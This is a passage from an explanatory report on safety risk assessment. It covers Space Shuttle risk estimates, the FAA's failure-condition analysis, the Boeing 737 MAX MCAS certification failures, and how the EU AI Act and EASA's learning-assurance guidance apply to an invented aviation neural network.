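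*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, even as NASA gained experience, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after events such as the two fatal accidents had exposed those causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues, and the changes after the second accident cut it by about 35%. Hamlin calculates that the risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 100 by the end.

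Risk also rose at times, as with the foam. A formal analysis could still be too optimistic, like one of limited scope in 1998 that put the risk at 1 in 234. A project therefore has to revise its estimates when the design changes as well as when something goes wrong.

### Anomalies that came to seem normal

Before the Challenger accident, O-rings had eroded on several flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. In one case, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman rejected the term, arguing that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load has no safety margin, even if it doesn't collapse.

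Feynman also found that the standards for approving a launch had gradually become less strict because officials took earlier successes as evidence of safety. Those successes were weak evidence, since after 24 flights without a loss, NASA could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 12% per flight, a range that includes the 1 in 9 calculated later.

The second accident followed a similar pattern. In January 2003, foam from the tank punctured the wing of the Shuttle Columbia during launch. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on many earlier flights, although the Shuttle's requirements did not allow debris to damage the orbiter. As the Shuttles kept landing safely, NASA began to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The board connected this with "normalization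 of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way an organisation gradually accepts events that should not happen.

CRM offers some protection against this, because managers must record the assumptions behind an accepted risk and review them regularly. It works much better if the team has defined a bad result in advance. For example, if "any hit on the wing's edge" is a written trigger, the manager has to make a fresh decision after a hit. Otherwise, managers can easily treat a safe landing as the reason to fly again.

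### A margin for unknown risks

A team can follow every step of CRM and still miss a risk or underestimate it. NASA's new handbook therefore asks projects to allow for unknown and underappreciated risks as well as the risks on their list. Benjamin and colleagues looked at past systems to estimate how large this allowance should be:

| System | Total early risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|
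| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 times |
| Commercial nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times |
| Space Shuttle, just before Challenger | about 5 times |
| US Atlas rocket | about 3 times |
| US Delta rocket | about the same |

If a new spacecraft is allowed at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing its crew, and its designers expect the total risk to be three times the known risk, the known risk must be no more than 1 in 300.

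The Delta did well because it was based on an older rocket, the Thor, and engineers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. For the rockets and the Shuttle, total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault that appeared.

The range from one to ten leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a manager in a hurry could argue that a new spacecraft resembles the Delta. Dezfuli and colleagues suggest basing the margin on warning signs such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. For example, robotic space missions that failed or were impaired tended to have too little funding for their complexity. These signs can justify a larger margin, but the team still needs tests and flight data to find out which faults to fix.

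## Aircraft safety assessment and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA lets each programme set its own limit on the risk of losing a crew, but manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must meet limits set by regulators. In the US, the main rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers most of an aircraft's systems and equipment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a closely matching rule. The manufacturer must show that its design complies before the FAA approves it.

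Most manufacturers do this with two guidelines from the engineering body SAE International, which issued the current editions in December 2023. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment methods. The FAA accepts these methods but also lets manufacturers propose others.

### Severity sets the limit

Engineers start from failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. They classify each condition by severity, which determines how probable the condition is allowed to be. The limits in the table are from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the rule. The last column gives the development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software and electronics involved.

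| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | D |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew or lower safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to fly accurately, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | B |
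| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | A |

The rule states probability limits in words, such as "extremely improbable" for catastrophic conditions, and the guidance supplies the numbers. Meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. The rule also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophic condition. With rare exceptions, engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is.

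The figure of one in a billion goes back to the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic system failures together. Because checking this total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

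10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

NASA's handbook divides its limits in much the same way, and the two methods have a similar weakness. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each at its limit, would reach three times the original total. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It says the figure is not a target for the accident rate.

Manufacturers cannot confirm by testing that a failure happens only once in a billion flight hours, because a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to fly that many hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, and its accuracy depends on their model of how the parts fail together. Where no sensible model exists, the FAA sometimes sets other requirements. For example, it exempts evacuation equipment from the probability limits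 because evacuations vary too much, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### Functional hazard assessment and fault trees

Suppose a new aircraft has two electronic channels for pitch control, and either can move the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft and its systems have to do and consider what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Loss of pitch control would be catastrophic, as would a channel pushing the nose down without a command if the pilots could not stop it.

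They do this early, when design changes are still cheap, and update it as the design develops. They also have to consider combinations of conditions, because two that are minor on their own can be catastrophic together.

Engineers then use a fault tree to work backwards from one failure condition to its causes. "Loss of pitch control" goes at the top, with an AND gate below it because both channels must fail. Under an AND gate, engineers multiply the probabilities of the failures if the failures are independent. Under an OR gate, where any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities if these are small. Engineers also work upwards from the parts in a failure modes and effects analysis, asking what each possible failure would do, and use the results in the fault tree.

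If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail during a one-hour flight is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the limit, but the rate rises with flight length. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, so both fail on 10⁻⁸ of flights. Divided by ten hours, that is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is the limit.

Hidden failures are worse. Suppose the second channel is a backup that can fail without anyone noticing. The FAA normally wants the chance that the backup has already failed to be at most 1 in 1,000, and the first channel must then fail no more than about once in a million hours. The first channel here fails ten times as often, so the chance of a failed backup must be ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000. If the backup fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, somebody would have to check it every ten flight hours.

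### When one cause defeats both channels

All of this multiplication assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of failures strike both at once, perhaps because water leaks into the bay that houses them. This is a common-cause failure, and it goes into the tree under an OR gate:

P(both fail) ≈ (10⁻⁵)² + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The design now misses its target by a factor of 100. The table compares three possible remedies for a one-hour flight:

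| Design | Independent failures | Shared failures | Total | Meets 10⁻⁹? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ | No |
| A third channel that shares the same weakness | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ | No |
| Two original channels, 0.005% of failures shared | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |

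Adding a third channel achieves practically nothing, while moving one of the two to a dry bay could solve the problem.

Even the last design might not pass. Under the FAA's guidance, failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent count as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable it is. So engineers have to look for shared causes of failure as well as estimate failure rates. In a zonal safety analysis, they examine which components are close together in each part of the aircraft. In a particular risk analysis, they trace the effects of one outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, on every system it could damage. In a common mode analysis, they look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect all the channels.

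### Software has no failure rate

Software doesn't wear out. An error in it has the same effect every time the same conditions arise, so engineers have no failure rate to enter in the fault tree. Two channels running identical software also contain the same errors. Testing every possible state of a complex system is impossible.

Aviation instead relies on development assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. The worse the effect of an error, the more work the manufacturer must do. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level C, tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

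A level A certificate doesn't mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. It shows how carefully people looked for errors. The method also depends on the requirements, because software that perfectly implements a bad requirement is still dangerous. ARP4754B therefore has manufacturers check that requirements are complete and correct before they verify the design against them. (Machine learning fits this approach poorly, because nobody writes out a trained model's behaviour as requirements.)

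### How Boeing classed MCAS

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail.

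The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined Boeing's safety analysis after the crashes. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, MCAS operated during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. It activated when either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high enough reading. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

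Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major. It reasoned that pilots would notice the movement quickly and could hold the aircraft level with the control column or the trim switches. If the nose kept going down, Boeing expected them to recognise the known emergency of a runaway stabiliser and follow its procedure, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches.

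This classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor, with the assumption about pilots in effect taking the place of a second. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours. That rate easily meets the limit for a major condition but is ten times too high for a hazardous one. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, no failure rate would have been low enough to justify relying on one sensor, and MCAS would have had to compare both.

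The FAA guidance in force at the time, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), arguably ruled this out even for a major condition. Under it, a single failure should not "significantly reduce the capability of the airplane" or the crew's ability to cope. Read literally, that is stricter than the current text, which bans single failures only when the result is catastrophic. Neither Boeing nor the FAA applied it that way to MCAS.

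### What the pilot tests left out

Boeing tested its assumption by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause that movement. In a real aircraft, the same reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests concerned the pilots' response to MCAS, whatever had triggered it.

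One bad sensor could therefore activate MCAS and simultaneously distract the pilots who were supposed to stop it. The tests could not reveal this common-cause failure, in which the pilots are the second channel.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes another warning Boeing had, from a simulator session in 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

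Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that he hadn't known of the test until he prepared for his interview in 2020. He also said he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots didn't intervene. But the hazard class depended on whether they would intervene in time. The one slow reaction was a good reason to test many more pilots with realistic warnings, though it doesn't show how often pilots would fail.

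### More authority, little new analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The maximum stabiliser movement per activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

The NTSB and the House committee give different accounts of what Boeing did after the change of March 2016. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator and concluded that the hazard class was still correct. The committee cites a presentation that Boeing gave the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash. It shows that Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the change and did not repeat it. The hazard table still gave the earlier limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

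Both accounts can be true, since Boeing could have repeated the pilot test without redoing the failure analysis. That would still have been a serious omission, because the pilot test did not include a bad sensor, and the failure analysis was where Boeing should have examined how one would affect the more powerful version.

Boeing had also judged that repeated activations were no worse than a single one. This was true only if the pilots fully reversed each activation before the next. Otherwise the movements added up, and two activations could move the stabiliser by 5 degrees.

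The FAA was poorly placed to notice the problem because it delegates much certification work to the manufacturer's employees and did not receive a clear account of MCAS. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted in The Columbian, found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA itself concluded that an independent reviewer could not have determined from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked.

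### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. The crew flew on to their destination using the manual trim wheel. The captain reported the speed, altitude and control-feel warnings to an engineer.

The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, which still had the fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it with their trim switches each time, but they did not fully reverse the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

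On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them after the second MCAS activation. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim commands, which suggests that the crew had turned the trim motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

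The three crews reacted differently from one another, and the NTSB concluded that none of their reactions matched Boeing's assumptions. It did not assess whether the pilots had made mistakes, because it was concerned with a certification process that still accepted such assumptions.

Boeing and the FAA defended the reliance on pilots. In November 2018, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not depend on a single point of failure, because a trained pilot was part of the system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee that he had not worried about the use of one sensor, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to act.

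This is a reasonable principle, since pilots do deal with many kinds of failure. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval, to avoid burdening pilots with unnecessary information. A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed also did not work on most MAX aircraft. The two Lion Air crews were the backup for a system Boeing had not told them about. MCAS became widely known among pilots only after the first crash.

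### Continued airworthiness

A manufacturer still has duties after certification. It must report specified kinds of failures and defects to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred, and airlines file their own reports. The FAA then assesses the risk to the rest of the fleet. If it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying with the directive, which can require an inspection, a new part or a different procedure, or ground the fleet.

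On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It added a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading to the flight manual and instructed pilots to leave the cut-out switches off for the rest of the flight. According to Aerospace America (2019), the directive did not mention MCAS. The directive was information for the user, the weakest kind of measure in the product safety hierarchy. The FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design, and expected the change by July 2019.

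On 3 December, FAA analysts estimated the risk of continuing to fly the 737 MAX. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS activated falsely. They predicted that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. The estimate covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, so it amounts to about one crash every two years.

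If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 432 million hours in that time. Fifteen crashes would be a rate of about 3.5 per 100 million hours, 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA therefore had its own evidence that "major" was the wrong class.

The fleet kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash, for a total of 387. The fleet was still small, so at the rate the analysts predicted, the aircraft in service between the two accidents had only about a 1% chance of a crash, by a rough calculation. An official who expected a fix within months might well have found that risk tolerable.

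But the 1% depends on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope. By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced the problem, and one of them had crashed. If one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would have been 2%. If half of all crews failed, the risk between the two accidents would have been far higher, at about 0.6 expected crashes. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and later crews had the directive to help them. Still, the analysts had good reason to try several values before anyone relied on the result.

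The National Academies reviewed the FAA's method in 2022 at the request of Congress and criticised it for using subjective judgements instead of data, The Columbian reports. The panel made 13 recommendations.

### What the FAA knew, and when it grounded the fleet

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident when it did the analysis. In a later written answer, he acknowledged that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The committee treats these statements as contradictory, but they are compatible if "root cause" means the outcome of the full investigation, which took a year. Even so, the FAA knew enough to order a redesign, and therefore to consider stopping flights until the redesign was ready.

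After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA waited three days before grounding the MAX, longer than any other aviation authority. Reports of the inspector general's 2023 review describe the delay differently. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that engineers had noticed the similarities between the crashes and urged an immediate grounding, but senior officials chose to wait for better flight data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA was obtaining and interpreting that data, not overriding internal recommendations. In either account, the FAA required more evidence to ground the MAX than to let it keep flying.

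The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday. But the guidance for that process was a decade old, and the agency lacked usable data on human performance. The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

### Whether the MAX complied

Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the certification of MCAS after the first crash and found no breach of the regulations. The inspector general also concluded that both had followed the established process. However, the inspector general found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2021). The committee considered two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system was broken.

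A manufacturer can follow the safety assessment process and still miss the safety objective. In each of the two crashes, a single faulty sensor led to the loss of the aircraft, which fail-safe design is meant to prevent. The hazard class was wrong, and every later step, including the probability limit and the use of one sensor, followed correctly from it. This could happen without Boeing or the FAA violating any procedure.

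When the committee published its findings, Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons" and cooperated fully, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The FAA told Fortune (2020) that it was already making improvements based on its own and independent reviews.

### What changed afterwards

The MAX returned to service after a 20-month grounding in the US. While Boeing was still working on the redesign, Air101 (2019) reported that MCAS would compare both sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would also activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. These changes, which Boeing could have included in the original design, remove the dependence on one sensor and prevent movements from accumulating over repeated activations.

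Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA ran simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation, prompted by whistleblowers, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. If that is right, the evidence on pilot reactions was compromised a second time.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and about how that system can fail. It also directed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them.

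Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that counts on the crew to deal with a failure should verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It should also consult pilots and specialists in human performance, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or wrongly. These checks would probably have exposed the problem with MCAS.

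Manufacturers may still treat the crew's response as successful once they judge that the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew errors. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots.

The FAA also amended rule 25.1309 in August 2024, but mostly to finish work begun before the MAX. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) deals mainly with hidden failures and with consistent criteria for different systems. It draws on proposals that an advisory group completed in 2010 and that Europe adopted in January 2020. The NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses date from 1999, 2002 and 2014, so none is among the seven that followed the MAX crashes.

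The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) now requires aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding hazards and controlling risks. The FAA has also used technical advisory boards to check whether its specialists have reviewed all the major issues in a certification and whether similar systems have caused problems on other aircraft. According to Union College, it formed one board for the MAX's return to service and another for the Boeing 777X.

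Disagreements about when to act on a known hazard continue. The MAX's engines have a device that limits damage after an event such as a bird strike. In two incidents in 2023, this device filled an aircraft with smoke. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the inspector general investigated after FAA staff disagreed over how to handle the risk, and concluded that the FAA should do more.

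## How the AI Act's requirements reach aviation AI

Suppose a company makes a camera system that finds the runway during an approach and shows the pilots whether the aircraft is lined up with it. A neural network, a type of software that learns patterns from examples, picks out the runway in the images. If it picked out a parallel taxiway instead, the aircraft could crash, so the system would count as a safety component under the AI Act. Even so, Article 9 does not bind the company directly, because civil aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I. Article 9 can reach the company only through aviation rules. (The camera system and all figures about it are invented.)

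### The legal route

Article 2(2) lists the few parts of the AI Act that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. In the amended text on Osborne Clarke's page, these are Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which include the amendments to sector laws. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the sector's own law contains the high-risk requirements.

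Article 108 links the AI Act to aviation by adding a paragraph to several articles of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety. When the Commission uses those articles to make rules on AI safety components, it must take Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into account. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* gives 27 July 2026 as the date from which this duty applies. Because the duty falls on the Commission, the camera company has nothing new to do until the aviation rules change.

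The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened this route. Article 108 had left out some of the Commission's powers to make aviation rules, so the Omnibus added the same paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation law. Its recitals call the change a "technical correction" and leave enforcement with the existing aviation authorities.

Machinery changed much more. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have amended the aviation regulation but not the machinery regulation. The final law moved machinery into Section B alongside aircraft, but it gave the Commission much firmer instructions for machinery:

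| | Civil aviation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules | Add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act |
| Articles of the AI Act | 8 to 15 | 8 to 15, plus 17 (quality management), 19 (logs), 72 (monitoring) and 73 (incidents) |
| Deadline | None | New rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Use of AI Act standards in the meantime | No provision | They give a presumption of conformity |

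*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a plain-language summary, describes the protection for machinery as moved rather than dropped. That seems fair for machinery but would be too generous for aviation, because the Commission could take Article 9 into account, conclude that aircraft safety assessment is already sufficient, and add very little.

Aviation's existing rules may be enough to deal with crash risk, since they already set numerical limits on failures and require defects to be reported. They do much less to protect fundamental rights. Suppose a cockpit camera monitors pilots for fatigue and misreads some faces more often than others. Those pilots could lose shifts even if no flight was ever in danger. Article 9 might still apply directly to the camera, because the exemption in Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk as part of a product, and a tool that monitors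 workers may also be high-risk under Annex III.

### What EASA has proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started work on AI before the Act existed. It published an AI roadmap in 2020 and a second version in May 2023. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out the roadmap's four levels of AI:

| Level | Division of work | Example for the camera system |
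|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information without direct contact with users or a link to decisions | It sorts recordings of past landings |
| 1 | AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | It shows the pilots where the runway is |
| 2 | AI acts automatically under human oversight | It steers the approach while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention | It lands an aircraft with nobody on board |

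The levels describe how much authority the AI has, not how dangerous its errors are. An error in a level 1 display could still cause a crash if the pilots had nothing to check it against. EASA therefore also considers the safety impact when it decides how much evidence to require.

EASA publishes its detailed guidance in a series of concept papers. The first, from 2021, covered level 1, and the second, from March 2024, added level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a ten-week consultation on a third, which adds level 3 as well as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (systems that use explicit rules or logic).

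The concept papers are not binding, but EASA already uses them to set conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describe this practice in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

The rules meant to implement the AI Act are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA designed this general framework first for the areas of aviation named in Article 108, with others to follow. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice in 2026 would connect the framework to the regulations for each area. Without that connection, the specifications would not change what the camera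 company has to prove. In September 2026, EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas.

EASA's framework has a counterpart for most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements:

| AI Act | EASA's framework |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A risk assessment before approval, covering ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI, with updates during use |
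| Data (Article 10) | Checks on how the company collected, selected and labelled data, and on whether they represent real operations |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Records that trace each version of the model back to its data |
| Logs (Article 12) | Recorded data for monitoring and accident investigation |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Explanations of the system's purpose, limits and outputs |
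| Human oversight (Article 14) | A realistic human role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance and robustness tests, and monitoring for drift and cyber threats |

The framework also has an ethics theme covering fairness and non-discrimination, which could catch the fatigue camera's errors. However, EASA calls only for "consideration" of these issues, while Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks to fundamental rights to an acceptable level.

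### The operational design domain

Before collecting data, the camera company has to define the network's operational design domain, the conditions under which the network must work as expected. The company might choose daylight, at least 5 km of visibility, and paved runways with standard markings. The aircraft has a wider operational domain, since it can also land at night with radio guidance.

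According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the design domain also guides which data the developer selects, collects and prepares. The paper proposes a method for defining these domains because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do it. This gap is serious because if the company forgets that a low sun can dazzle the camera, it will probably leave those images out of both the training data and the tests, and the test results will then look excellent. Boeing made much the same mistake when it left the false sensor reading out of its simulator tests of MCAS.

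### Learning assurance

Engineers can trace conventional aircraft software from its requirements to lines of code, but no line of code in a trained network implements a requirement such as "ignore taxiways", because the network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the usual measure of test coverage also becomes useless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single image can give 100% coverage.

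EASA's approach is learning assurance, which requires the company to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The company also has to show that the network performs well enough, including on new images and slightly altered ones.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. EASA worked on this process with the company Daedalean, and EASA slides from the project show its main steps. For the camera system, the process would run roughly as follows:

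1. The company sets requirements for the network, such as finding the start of the runway to within 10 metres.
2. It collects and labels images, then divides them into separate sets for training, validation and final testing.
3. It trains the network and records the data and settings for each version.
4. It tests the trained network on images that played no part in training.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may require rounding its weights.
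6. It tests the converted network on that computer, then the complete system.

The last two steps matter because the company trains the network on powerful machines on the ground. Rounding the network's numbers for the installed version could shift its estimate of the runway's position by a few metres in some images, so a good result from step 4 does not prove that this version works.

### How much data is enough

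The test images have to be independent of the training images. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records thousands of nearly identical images on each approach. If the company puts some frames from an approach into training and others into testing, the network can score well by recognising that approach. The company should keep all the images from each approach, and preferably from each airport, in the same set.

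The effective sample is therefore much smaller than the number of images. A test with 300,000 images from 100 approaches is closer to 100 independent trials than to 300,000. If the network makes no serious error on any approach, the company can be 95% confident only that the network fails on fewer than about 3% of approaches. To show a failure rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 300,000 approaches without a failure.

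EASA wants quantified limits on how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data, supported by theory as well as tests. Calculating useful limits is still partly a research problem. According to an EASA-hosted report, several areas need more work to find efficient and practicable ways to comply. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, studied how to calculate such limits, along with data completeness and robustness.

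In the meantime, EASA limits where companies may use machine learning. At first, it will accept only networks trained on labelled examples before installation, and it won't accept any in components at development assurance levels A or B, the two strictest. A company also may not give its network a less strict level just because the network is one part of a larger system. If a wrong runway display could cause a crash that the pilots can't reliably prevent, the camera system would probably not qualify yet.

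The installed network is also not allowed to keep learning in flight. The company can retrain it on the ground and release the new version through a controlled change process. The restriction prevents the network from behaving differently on each aircraft, but a known weakness stays in the fleet until the company tests and installs an update.

### Monitoring and the pilots

The camera system needs a way to detect when it is outside its design domain. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the approaches outside the domain but gives a false warning on 2% of those inside it. If 50 of every 10,000 approaches are outside the domain, it would give about 48 correct warnings and 199 false ones. About four in five warnings would be false, and pilots would soon ignore them. A less sensitive monitor would give fewer false warnings but miss more of the approaches outside the domain.

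Companies also have to monitor performance across the fleet. EASA says in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, that they must define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The records should also let investigators reconstruct what the network showed the pilots before an accident.

EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and inspectors, who need enough insight into the network to find the causes of errors, from explanations for pilots, who need information they can use within seconds. A map of which pixels influenced the result might help an engineer, but a plain signal that the system can no longer detect the runway would be more useful to a pilot at 200 feet.

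In its September paper, EASA warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether people could realistically perform their expected role in abnormal conditions. For the camera system, that would mean simulator tests in which the display is wrong while the crew is handling a radio call and another warning.

### A neural network that recommends cruising levels

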